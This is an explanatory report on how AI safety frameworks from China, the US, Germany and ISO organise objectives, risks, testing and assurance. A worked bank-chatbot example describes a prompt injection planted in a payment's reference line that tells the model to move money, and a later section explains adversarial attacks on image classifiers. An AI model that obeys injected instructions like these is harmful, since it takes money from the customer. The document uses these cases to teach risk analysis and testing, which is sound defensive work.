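# How AI safety frameworks organise objectives, risks, testing and assurance

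## The four layers of a safety framework

An AI safety framework is a document in which a government, a standards body or a company sets out how it will define, assess and manage the risks of AI systems. These frameworks range from statutes to a few pages on a company's website, and they differ widely in vocabulary and legal force. Most give some answer to four questions: what we want from the system, what could go wrong, what we observed when we tested it, and why anyone should believe the result. A 2021 Chinese white paper covers each question in a separate part, which makes its structure useful for comparing other frameworks.

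A safety framework has four layers. *Objectives* are the properties or outcomes that a system must achieve, such as fairness or robustness (continuing to work when inputs are odd or hostile). Many documents call them security objectives or safety goals. *Risk categories* are classes of possible harm, which authors may sort by source, by victim or by how the harm comes about. The full set of categories and its sorting rule form a risk taxonomy. *Testing*, or evaluation, covers any procedure that produces evidence about what a system does or can do, including benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scored answers), trials with people, and red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail. *Assurance* is the grounds for someone other than the developer to be confident that a safety claim is true.

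Assurance is distinct from testing and trust, though people easily confuse them. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, define assurance as "grounds for confidence" that a product meets its requirements. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, also describes it as a state in which the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence. Customers' confidence may not match the grounds for it, since they may trust an untested system or distrust one that has passed every test. A test result is one of several grounds for confidence, and its weight depends on who ran the test, how much of the system they could see and whether the developer chose which results to publish.

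### A bank's chatbot

Suppose a retail bank puts a chatbot on its website. The bank buys the language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce replies, and connects it to the logged-in customer's account records. The chatbot explains fees and lists recent payments. A later version can also make transfers.

The bank begins by setting objectives for the chatbot. It should answer accurately, show customers only their own data, serve people with weak English as well as it serves everyone else, and move no money without the customer's consent. These objectives still need to be made more precise. For example, someone has to decide whether "accurately" means without any errors or as accurately as the bank's own call centre.

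Next the staff list risks: a wrong overdraft fee, a leaked balance, poor help for customers who write in broken English. Testers then put 500 fee questions to the chatbot, and a red team spends a week trying to extract other people's data. When a test of *n* independent trials produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95 percent confidence). So even if all 500 answers are right, the chatbot could still get about 0.6 percent of questions wrong, which is 120 wrong answers a day if customers ask 20,000 questions. The estimate holds only if the test questions resemble the ones customers ask.

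Finally, the bank's board or its regulator wants reasons to believe all this. The bank can offer its test records, a report from an outside laboratory, a plan for monitoring live conversations and a rule to repeat the tests on every new version of the model. It can arrange this evidence into a safety case, which is a structured argument that the chatbot is acceptably safe for its use.

The risk list omits what engineers call prompt injection. Anyone who knows a customer's account number can send that customer one cent and use the payment's reference line to write an instruction to transfer money to the sender. When the customer asks for recent payments, the model reads that instruction along with everything else. The staff who drew up the risk list considered only what people might type into the chat window, and the testers wrote their tests from the list, so no test includes a hostile reference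 line. The outside laboratory correctly confirms that the chatbot passed every test in the plan, but the customer still loses the money.

Gaps higher or lower in the stack also cause problems. If the bank had left out the objective of serving people with weak English, its staff would have had no reason to count bad service to them as a harm. If the red team is lazy, its clean report looks the same as a clean report on a sound system. A bank that tests thoroughly but shows its results to no one may well have a safe chatbot, but outsiders can't verify that. Problems found in use also have to lead to changes in the higher layers. A complaint from a live customer should add a new risk to the list, and that risk should lead to new tests.

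### Safety, security and *anquan*

Specialists writing in English usually separate safety, the absence of accidental harm, from security, protection against deliberate harm. The chatbot's wrong fee is a safety problem and the hostile reference line is a security problem. Mandarin has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both. Nyman, who studies Chinese security politics, adds that the word can also mean "stable", and argues that this blending of meanings shapes how people in China understand security.

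Translators therefore have to choose, and they choose differently. When the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China issued *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services, its drafters used "basic security requirements" in the English title. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, used "safety" in most places in its translation, explaining that the standard mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. Yet in translating a white paper on AI standards by the China Electronics Standardization Institute (2019), the same translation company and CSET editor used "security" wherever the choice was debatable. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's paper also has "AI Security" in its title. Both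 words can appear in a single document. The English text of *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has "safety" in the title and "security" in its opening principle.

So a reader can't conclude from how often "security" appears in an English version that Chinese regulators care mostly about hackers, because the translator chose that word. Vocabulary doesn't explain every difference, though. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) acknowledges that the terms are vague everywhere, but still finds that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally.

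English speakers sometimes treat the choice between "safety" and "security" as a policy signal. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, read the change as one of several signs that checking models for catastrophic risks before release is no longer central to public debate. The institute's Chinese name could have stayed the same, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

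### The older pattern in computer security

Security engineers worked out how to connect the four layers well before there were chatbots to certify. Their standard is the Common Criteria, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish as ISO/IEC 15408, and it applies to products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) reports that the standard unified earlier American, Canadian and European criteria. It also reports that by March 2021 the arrangement under which governments recognise each other's certificates had 31 members, of which 17 issue certificates and 14 only accept them.

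An evaluation starts from a "security problem definition". This is mainly a list of threats, each of which names an agent, an adverse action and the asset it affects, such as a hacker copying confidential files from a company network. The definition also records the organisation's own policies and any assumptions about the product's surroundings. Security objectives are derived from this definition, written in ordinary language, and divided between the product and its environment. The product's objectives are then translated into functional requirements, using a standardised vocabulary that lets buyers compare products. A separate set of assurance requirements specifies how evaluators will check the product against all of this.

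Each objective must trace back to at least one threat, policy or assumption, and each of those must have at least one objective that addresses it. The same rule applies between functional requirements and the product's objectives. In the standard's example, threat T17 is an agent who reads confidential information in transit between A and B, and objective OT12 is that the product keeps everything sent between A and B confidential. The standard also requires an argument that meeting the objective counters the threat.

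Tracing would have helped the bank spot a listed risk that had no matching objective. It would not have caught the reference-line threat, because that threat was never listed. The Common Criteria treat the problem definition as "axiomatic", meaning that the standard does not cover how it is derived, and caution in a note that the usefulness of an evaluation "strongly depends" on the quality of that definition. Evaluators also take the assumptions about the environment as true and do not test them.

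The Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, and each level adds to what evaluators examine.

| Level | What evaluators have to work with | Attack they check the product against |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Interface specification and user guidance; the developer need not help | Weaknesses already public |
| EAL2 | Also a basic design description and the developer's test results | Basic |
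| EAL3 | Also fuller test coverage and controls on the development environment | Basic |
| EAL4 | Also a modular design and the implementation itself, such as source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Also semi-formal design descriptions | Moderate |

The scale balances assurance against cost, and EAL4 is the highest level that developers are likely to find economically feasible for an existing product line. A higher level means that evaluators checked more rigorously whether the product works as documented, not that the product counters more threats.

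According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the developer sets out the claims for its product in a document called the security target and supplies the evidence, and a private laboratory evaluates it. Brown (2024), in *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9*, records that Huawei's toolkit for building deep-learning models was certified this way at EAL4, with an added requirement on flaw reporting. Huawei paid for the evaluation, the laboratory SGS Brightsight carried it out in Delft, and TrustCB, which runs the Dutch certification scheme, issued the certificate. The evaluators repeated all of Huawei's tests, added some of their own and spent six weeks on attacks without finding an exploitable weakness.

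However, they certified only the toolkit's ability to generate adversarial samples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, and to harden image-recognition models against them. Applications that train a model with MindSpore, or run a trained one, were out of scope, so the certificate does not cover any model built with the toolkit. The current edition of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Evaluation criteria for IT security* (2026), states that an evaluation has meaning only for the properties and methods it used, and that a poor choice of either "can result in meaningless evaluation results".

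### Why a learned model fits the pattern badly

The chatbot's model is hard to certify in the same way because its requirements are hard to trace to its implementation. In conventional software, a programmer writes code to meet a requirement, and an evaluator can trace the requirement to particular lines. A language model learns its behaviour through training, which adjusts a huge number of numerical weights until the outputs fit the data well enough. No identifiable weight implements "never reveal another customer's balance". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) finds the same problem in aviation, where the software standard DO-178C requires engineers to trace requirements to code and back. For a neural network, the "code" is the training process and the weights, and no requirements document specifies either.

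Even for ordinary programs, specifications were never as complete as the pattern requires. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells an old case in which a computer controlled a chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the program was required to leave all controlled variables as they were. The system engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant software values such as the setting of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the valve had opened to add catalyst. The program left the valve open, which was correct under the programmers' reading, and the reactor overheated.

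Shaw concludes that engineers should stop treating a specification as complete and a product as simply correct or incorrect. Shaw instead proposes "credentials", lists in which each entry gives a property, its value, the credibility of that value and the source of the estimate. The bank might record a wrong-fee rate below 0.6 percent, with medium credibility, from a 500-question test, and later add a worse figure from live monitoring alongside it. Credentials suit a learned model better than a pass or fail against a specification, because any assurance about such a model's output is probabilistic.

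*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), which deals with automated driving, attributes much of the difficulty to the open setting in which such systems work rather than to learning. Cars meet situations that nobody foresaw, whatever kind of software steers them. Similarly, if the bank replaced its model with hand-written rules, its engineers could again trace every reply to a requirement, but they still could not list everything that customers might type or strangers might put in a reference line. The bank's list of threats is therefore incomplete. Because the model is learned, evaluators also have no design to follow from requirement to behaviour, so they depend heavily on samples of what the chatbot does.

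### Whom a framework binds, and who checks

Two documents with identical risk lists can differ completely in legal force. A law binds everyone within its scope, and a public authority can enforce it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has an AI Office with regulatory powers. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the British, American and Japanese government institutes tested advanced models and helped to develop standards but had no such powers. Not every law provides for outside checks. Seth and Sankarapu note that California's SB-53 covers catastrophic risk, as did the vetoed bill SB-1047 before it, but drops that bill's third-party safety determinations and relies on disclosure and incident reports.

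Standards are voluntary unless a contract, a purchasing rule or a regulator makes compliance a condition of doing business. Committees of experts write them, companies adopt them, and accredited laboratories may check whether the companies comply. China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654, is formally a recommended one (as the "T" indicates), but it supports the official filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

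Voluntary frameworks, such as TC260's, are not binding, and an organisation that adopts one usually checks its own compliance. A company policy binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can rewrite it. The company's own staff do most of the checking, sometimes with outside testers it invites. The bank may have to deal with privacy law, a standard named in a contract, a regulator's guidance and its model supplier's policy all at once, and it has no say over the supplier's policy.

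An instrument's legal force is a poor guide to whether outsiders can check its claims. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 instruments, from binding laws to company frameworks. For each, they compared the access to a system that the accepted evidence requires with the access that independent testers can usually get. In each of the seven cases they examined most closely, the available access was insufficient for at least one claim. Singapore's AI Verify, a voluntary scheme, did best of the seven, ahead of both the European and the Californian law, because many of its claims break down into parts that an outsider can test. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the grading involves judgement, and they write from a company laboratory in support of their own proposal.

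## The 2021 Chinese white paper and its four parts

Searches in Chinese and English found neither the text of the white paper that puts the four layers in this order nor an account of it, and its title and issuer remain unconfirmed. Only the outline is available, which lists security objectives, then risk categories, testing and assurance. That is enough to sort other frameworks by, but it does not show which objectives the paper sets, which tests it recommends or whether it specifies pass marks. Two other Chinese white papers from the same year have similar titles but cannot substitute for it. CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021) surveys China's existing and planned AI standards, and CAICT's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) covers the qualities that make a system worth trusting.

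The word "assurance" can also mislead in translation. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for tidying up Chinese technical vocabulary, provisionally translates "AI assurance" as *baozhang* (保障) and notes that China's national standard for AI terms has no widely accepted equivalent. *Baozhang* can also mean a safeguard or a guarantee, so a Chinese chapter whose title is translated as "assurance" might describe what a company does to keep its system safe rather than an outsider's grounds for believing that the company has succeeded. For the bank's chatbot, a chapter on safeguards would cover a filter on payment reference lines, while a chapter on an outsider's grounds for confidence would cover the outside laboratory's report.

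Other Chinese documents from 2018 to 2021 are much better preserved. They show that researchers, officials and companies disagreed about how to divide up the subject more than the four-part outline suggests.

### CAICT's two schemes

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, published a white paper on AI security in 2018. In the excerpts that DigiChina translated, CAICT divides the subject into risks, applications and management.

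CAICT listed six classes of risk: cybersecurity, data, algorithms, information content, society and national security. The social risks included unemployment caused by automation, which most engineers would not call a security problem. The second part, on applications, covered the use of AI to provide security, including intrusion detection and fraud control as well as censorship and the monitoring of public opinion. This part has no counterpart among the four layers, because a tool can be very good at detecting banned posts without being safe in any of the senses the bank cares about.

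CAICT's 2018 paper had no separate part on objectives. Testing was one of six topics under management, alongside laws, standards, technical methods, trained staff and a "controllable ecology", which meant reducing weaknesses in China's own AI industry. CAICT described testing mostly as something China still had to build. It wanted shared libraries of test samples, testing tools, a pool of expert evaluators and a public platform for testing and certification.

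A year later TC260, also known as NISSTC, published a narrower paper, the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), which concentrates on the security of AI itself. It reviews laws and existing standards, analyses risks and then sets out a plan for new standards, according to the contents list published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work.

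CAICT's next scheme, from December 2020, comes closest to the four layers. 魏, 魏 and colleagues (2020) set it out in *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* ("AI Security Framework"), working with Baidu, Tencent, the security company 360, the start-up RealAI and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They believed that nobody in the world had yet proposed a security framework for AI, and that frameworks for ordinary computer systems did not fit it. Their framework has four dimensions: objectives, capabilities, technology and management. A company first sets its objectives, then builds the capabilities it needs through technical measures and internal management.

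魏 and colleagues derived the objectives from risks, although risks are not one of the four dimensions. They first mapped what can go wrong at eight stages of a system's life, from the first idea to disposal. Some of these risks are failures of testing itself. Before release, testers may check too little and miss faults from earlier stages. If a system goes on learning after release, they may fail to update their test data. Even at the end of its life, a system can leak personal data if its owner deletes it carelessly.

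From this map the authors derived six objectives. They describe tests in a separate chapter, and matching the two gives the following table.

| Objective | How the framework proposes to check it |
|---|---|
| Lawful and ethical use | The company or a third party reviews the system's purpose |
| Reliable functions under human control | Testers disturb the inputs at random, or attack them deliberately |
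| Secure and trustworthy data | Testers check compliance with data law and simulate data theft |
| Fair decisions | Testers compare results between groups, on fixed data or in a simulation |
| Explainable behaviour | People judge whether the explanation makes sense; no quantitative method existed |
| Traceable events | No test of its own |

Testers can quantify at least part of reliability, but 魏 and colleagues call the lack of trustworthy measures a prominent bottleneck for explainability. They also set no pass marks, so a company could adopt all six objectives, run every available test and still not know whether its system was good enough.

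The second dimension, capabilities, has five levels, adapted from the "sliding scale of cyber security", which Robert M. Lee, an analyst at the training organisation SANS, published in 2015.

1. *Architecture security*: the company designs protection into the system, for example by making a self-driving car hand control back to the driver in an emergency.
2. *Passive defence*: it adds protective components around the system, such as a detector for tampered inputs.
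3. *Active defence*: specialists monitor the running system, investigate incidents and respond to them.
4. *Threat intelligence*: those specialists collect and use information about attackers and their methods.
5. *Counterattack*: the company traces attackers and takes legal action against them.

Each level builds on the one before, is harder to reach and brings a smaller return on the money spent. 魏 and colleagues thought the technology of 2020 could support only the first two, and the other three still needed new theory and tools. CAICT's levels rank how well a company can defend itself, while the evaluation assurance levels of the Common Criteria rank how closely an evaluator has examined a product, and a product can be unsafe despite a high level on either scale.

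The framework deals mainly with weaknesses in the AI system and its infrastructure. For harm from misuse, it relies mostly on laws and industry regulators to control users, while companies check in advance that an application's purpose is lawful. One of the white paper's three case studies is about deepfakes, which fit awkwardly into this division. It includes a 2019 fraud in which criminals used a faked voice on the telephone to obtain €220,000 from a company. The voice software worked as its makers intended, so it would have done well in a reliability test, and greater reliability would have made it more useful to the fraudsters.

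For assurance, the framework offers self-assessment, third-party assessment and an internal body that regularly checks whether staff follow the rules. The third party can work independently or look only at points that the company's own review left in doubt. The white paper doesn't specify how much of the system an outside assessor must be able to see. It therefore gave Chinese companies a fairly detailed guide to defending their systems, with little to help customers and regulators judge the result.

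### Two additions in 2021

CAICT wrote its July 2021 white paper with JD Explore Academy, the research arm of the online retailer JD.com. Digital Policy Alert's *Published White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* lists security, transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy among the standards for trustworthy systems. Some of these repeat the objectives of 2020, but accountability applies to the people and companies behind a system as much as to the software. CAICT recommends protecting systems with federated learning, where organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can work out one person's data from the results. It also recommends more legislation and a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence, which the six objectives of 2020 do not cover.

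NorwAI's *AI governance and standardization in China* reports that the July paper describes third-party evaluation and, more unusually, suggests that AI companies and insurers explore insurance for AI products. Insurers would quantify the risk of accidents and compensate people who suffer them. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, which gives it a motive that a hired laboratory lacks. But it needs a record of past accidents to set a price, and new systems have none. Its financial incentive also covers only harms for which someone can claim. If the bank's chatbot gives slightly worse answers to thousands of customers with weak English, few of them will notice, let alone claim, so the insurer has little reason to raise the bank's premium.

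China was also developing standards for algorithms in 2021. In March its central bank (中国人民银行) issued *人工智能算法金融应用评价规范* (2021), a specification for evaluating AI algorithms in finance, which took effect the same day. A more general draft, Shangguan, Hu and colleagues' *Information security technology-Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* (2021), followed in July. It gives developers security guidelines and sets out procedures for assessing how vulnerable an algorithm is to cyberattack. TC260 opened the draft for comments in August, and Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Security specifications and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* summarises it as covering risks, measures against them and ways to assess safety.

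All six organisations behind CAICT's 2020 framework, and several of the same people, also helped to draft this standard. TC260's later white paper, *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* ("White Paper on AI Security Standardisation"; 姚, 上官 and colleagues, 2023), describes a version close to publication. That version sets requirements for each stage of an algorithm's life and for services that use the algorithm, with matching evaluation methods, a pattern that resembles the Common Criteria. The standard was a step towards something that an evaluator could use, because the 2020 framework had described ways to test reliability and fairness but did not tie them to requirements that a system had to pass.

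姚 and colleagues call it China's first national standard on AI security. According to Code of China's *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023), a translation vendor's entry for the final text, it took effect on 1 March 2024. That was 31 months after the draft, and ChatGPT was released in between.

### Testing an image classifier

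The typical test of this period was for image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Researchers had known since 2014 that adversarial samples (also called adversarial examples) could fool a classifier even when the change to the picture was too small for people to see. In November 2020, 魏 and colleagues counted about 17,370 papers on such attacks and defences against them, more than on any other AI security topic they searched for. *A Review of Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Image Classification* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2022) is a long journal article on the evaluation methods alone.

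A tester can measure the clean accuracy of a road-sign classifier by collecting 1,000 photographs that were not in its training data. If the classifier labels 960 of them correctly, its clean accuracy is 96 percent. These numbers are invented, but the procedure is common.

Next the tester adds random noise, which changes each pixel's brightness by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A person would barely notice the change. The classifier still gets 940 images right. This tests natural robustness, which is robustness to disturbances that arise without an attacker, such as those from cameras and weather.

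For the adversarial test the tester keeps the same limit but chooses the change deliberately. If *x* is the picture, *y* the correct label and *f* the classifier, the tester looks for a change *δ* such that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, with no pixel changed by more than 8.

A quick way to find one is to calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would push the classifier towards a mistake, then move every pixel the full 8 steps in its harmful direction. Suppose the classifier then gets 620 pictures right, while a slower attack that takes forty small steps and recalculates the directions after each one leaves only 310 right.

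The classifier's accuracy under attack is therefore at most 31 percent on these pictures, since a better attack could lower it further. With 1,000 pictures, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. Replacing the quick attack with the slow one changed the result by 31 points. A tester who reports accuracy under attack without naming the attack leaves out the most important detail, and a developer who wants a good score can choose a weak attack.

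The developer now retrains the classifier on altered pictures, as 魏 and colleagues recommend. This usually helps against attacks but makes the classifier somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures.

| Pictures right out of 1,000 | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 960 | 880 |
| Random noise | 940 | 870 |
| One-step attack | 620 | 650 |
| Forty-step attack | 310 | 550 |

Which classifier is safer depends on how often attackers alter signs and how much damage each kind of mistake does. If attackers use the stronger attack on a share *p* of the signs, the original classifier is right in 0.96(1 − *p*) + 0.31*p* of cases and the retrained one in 0.88(1 − *p*) + 0.55*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.25, so if every mistake is equally bad, the retrained one is better only when attackers alter more than a quarter of the signs, which would be an extraordinary amount of vandalism.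 But if a mistake under attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, perhaps because attackers pick the stop signs at busy junctions, the retrained one is better once they alter more than about 3 percent. The test results are the same in both cases, so they can't show which classifier to use until someone decides how much each kind of mistake matters.

The limit of 8 steps also excludes attacks that make large changes to only a few pixels, as a sticker does. In 2018 Baidu's security team showed that a specially made picture stuck to the back of a car could hide the car from a self-driving system. Attackers can use such stickers whether or not the test plan covers them, and a classifier that scores well against small changes across the whole image may still miss the car.

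### The case for starting with objectives

The road sign example gives one good reason to put objectives before tests. Without an objective, a tester can produce numbers but can't say whether they are good. Testing should similarly come before assurance, because an outsider needs evidence to justify confidence.

Another reason to put objectives ahead of risks is that attacks change quickly, while what people want from a system changes slowly. One of 魏 and colleagues' design principles is therefore that a framework should aim at the underlying goal of a secure system, so that it can take in new risks and defences as they appear. Their second objective is that a system always behaves as expected and remains under human control. It predates concern about hidden instructions in a chatbot's payment data, but it covers that attack. If the bank's staff had started from their objective that no money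 should move without the customer's consent, and asked what could cause a payment without that consent, they would have had a reason to examine everything the model reads, including the reference line.

A list of objectives also has gaps, which people often find by thinking about threats. For example, 魏 and colleagues name model theft as an attack and recommend hidden watermarks to help an owner prove that a model was copied, but none of their six objectives requires a company to prevent the theft. The closest one protects only data. The tracing rule in the Common Criteria would have exposed this gap because it requires every threat to have an objective that addresses it. The Common Criteria put threats first for this purpose, as does *Guidelines for security management of using artificial intelligence technology* (2022) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

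Objectives can also be too vague to guide anyone. The European assessment catalogue *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says that the safety objectives of the EU's own expert group are far from being usable in a standard. Similarly, "reliable" was not enough to choose a road-sign classifier until someone specified how serious each kind of mistake was.

On balance, the order works well for explaining a framework and judging test results, but less well as a set of steps to follow once. CAICT worked from risks to objectives but presented the objectives first. A company that does the same should check the two lists against each other afterwards.

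### What language models changed

The road-sign test was possible because every picture had one correct label and the tester could measure how much a picture had changed. Tests of language models lack both features. A customer's question about overdraft fees has many acceptable answers and many more that are subtly wrong, so somebody has to grade each reply, and graders disagree. Text also has no good equivalent of the 8-step limit, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewording may leave it unchanged.

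Developers' objectives also expanded to cover the opinions in a system's output. None of the six objectives of 2020 was directly about these, and the question hardly arose for systems such as road-sign classifiers, which have no opinions. 姚 and colleagues describe how developers train a model on dialogues that people have written, have people rank its answers, and then train it further to produce the kind of answer that ranked highly. In doing so, developers build in their own views about politics and ethics, on which the world has no agreed answers. 姚 and colleagues conclude that a model trained on values at odds with China's "social consensus" could threaten the country's "ideological security". Any developer who ranks answers has to decide which ones to prefer, though critics of Chinese policy may see this objective as censorship.

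The privacy concerns raised in 2020 were mainly that people would steal training data or reconstruct it from a model. By 2023, 姚 and colleagues were also worried about information that users volunteer. People are less careful in conversation, and an employee who pastes a confidential document into a chatbot may be giving it to the company that trains the next version. This can happen without an attacker or a fault in the model.

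General-purpose models have also made it harder to divide responsibilities as the 2020 framework does. Under that framework, a company should check at the outset whether a system's purpose is lawful in its particular business setting. But a language model can be used in many settings. Its developer can't foresee what a bank will connect it to, and the bank doesn't know what went into its training, so each can carry out only part of the check. It has also become harder to rely on laws governing users to deal with misuse, since the same model can help with both customer service and fraud.

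姚 and colleagues report that explanations had become harder to produce as models grew, and that there was still no agreed way to tell whether a system was explainable. Definitions of reliability and fairness still differed between documents, five years after CAICT had called for common standards. 姚 and colleagues ask for unified definitions and measures, and for new standards for generative AI.

Standards writers have since started to treat systems that classify separately from systems that generate. A draft from 四川省网络空间安全协会 (2025), the cyberspace security association of Sichuan province, refers back to the national algorithm standard and keeps a chapter on testing with adversarial attacks, but it gives each kind of system its own chapter of requirements and assessment methods. The 2025 national standard for generative AI services goes further and sets numerical thresholds (*Frontier Safety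 Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

CAICT (中国信息通信研究院) has revised its framework since 2020 and does not regard testing as solved. The foreword to its January 2026 research report on governing AI security, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, describes defences against AI risks as still exploratory, and testing as harder than for conventional network and data security.

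## Frameworks that start from the qualities of a trustworthy system

CAICT's 2020 framework had no pass marks. Some American and German frameworks leave them out deliberately, on the grounds that a system's safety depends on where people use it and what for. On this view, a framework should name the qualities of a trustworthy system and describe a repeatable process for achieving them, and the organisation that builds or uses the system should set the limits.

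The German catalogue *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with machine translation. The BLEU score rates a machine's translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human one. A German standards roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 for translating social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters, so a program that scores 40 is good enough for the posts but not for the letters.

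### NIST's framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that develops measurement methods and standards, released its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. NIST wrote it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government.

AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an entry in a database of AI policies, summarises NIST's view that a trustworthy system is valid, reliable, safe, secure, accountable, transparent, explainable, privacy-enhanced and fair, with harmful bias managed. The list overlaps heavily with CAICT's six objectives. Safety is only one of these qualities, and it can conflict with others. If the bank's chatbot explains exactly why it blocked a transfer, honest customers will find it more transparent, but fraudsters will learn what to avoid.

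In slides titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences are. By this definition, 120 slightly wrong answers about fees a day may be a smaller risk than one fraudulent transfer a month. NIST doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

The process has four functions, which the bank could apply to its chatbot as follows.

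- *Govern*: the board decides who is responsible for the chatbot, who can switch it off and how much risk the bank will accept.
- *Map*: staff describe the setting and identify risks. They record who uses the chatbot, which accounts it can reach and everything it reads.
- *Measure*: testers estimate how likely and how serious those risks are.
- *Manage*: the bank ranks the risks and acts on them. It might make customers confirm every transfer on a separate screen, or remove transfers altogether.

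NIST intends the *govern* function to cover all of an organisation's risk management, while the other three functions can apply to one system at one stage of its life. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an online summary, counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories under the four functions.

Three of the four layers have a clear counterpart here: the qualities are objectives, *map* produces the list of risks and *measure* is testing. Assurance has no clear counterpart. The bank can invite outside assessors, but NIST issues no certificate, and the bank doesn't have to share its results.

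### Profiles, and a revision under way

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies and sectors through profiles. The generative AI profile of July 2024 proposes actions against twelve risks. Four concern what a model produces: information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; confabulation (false statements presented as fact); dangerous, violent or hateful content; and obscene or degrading content. Six concern data privacy, information security, intellectual property, harmful bias, environmental impacts and damage to the integrity of public information. The other two arise from poorly arranged interactions between people and the system, and from third-party components.

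The profile would have helped the bank, because it treats prompt injection as an information security risk and dependence on a model supplier as a separate risk. But the bank would still have had to work out that an attacker could inject a prompt through a payment's reference line.

In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for another profile, for operators of critical infrastructure. It is also revising the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a blog post for risk managers, reports that the four functions will stay. Three of the generative AI profile's twelve risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) are close to the subjects the White House wants removed. A government can therefore change which qualities the framework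 covers without changing its process, and an organisation that follows the process faithfully may then stop looking for some harms.

The framework's vocabulary may change too. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). NIST has renamed its AI topic page *Super intelligence* but still lists the framework there under its old name.

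In July 2026, NIST also announced a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). These grades could help the bank compare suppliers, but the bank would still have to decide what grade its customers need.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. An anonymous reference page, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, calls it "the certifiable complement" to NIST's framework. The standard sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for its work on AI. The organisation must assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems, audit itself, have its managers review the results and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor checks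 whether it does so.

Ordinary computer security has the same division. ISO 27001 covers how an organisation manages security, while the Common Criteria cover the testing of a product. ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI counterpart of ISO 27001. If the bank's model supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the bank knows that the supplier has a procedure for assessing risks and that an auditor has examined it. The bank still doesn't know how often the model gives wrong answers, because the auditor did not certify the model.

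A companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, builds on ISO's general risk management standard. It gives guidance on managing AI risk but sets no requirements, so organisations can't get certified against it.

The advantage of certifying the organisation is that a supplier with a working management system will also assess new versions of its model. A test report describes only one version, which the supplier may replace within months. The certificate is therefore useful evidence of how a company is likely to behave, though it is weak evidence about any particular model.

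### The Fraunhofer catalogue

The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the University of Bonn developed the most explicit version of this approach, the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. They published this catalogue in German in July 2021 and in English in January 2023. It is about 160 pages long and is mainly for assessing products, though it includes some requirements for the organisations that run them.

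Fraunhofer's researchers wanted to fill gaps in two earlier German schemes. The Federal Office for Information Security had issued criteria for auditing AI cloud services, but gave no guidance on judging whether a particular system met them. The AI Ethics Impact Group had proposed quality levels modelled on the energy labels of appliances, which would inform buyers but involved no detailed technical analysis.

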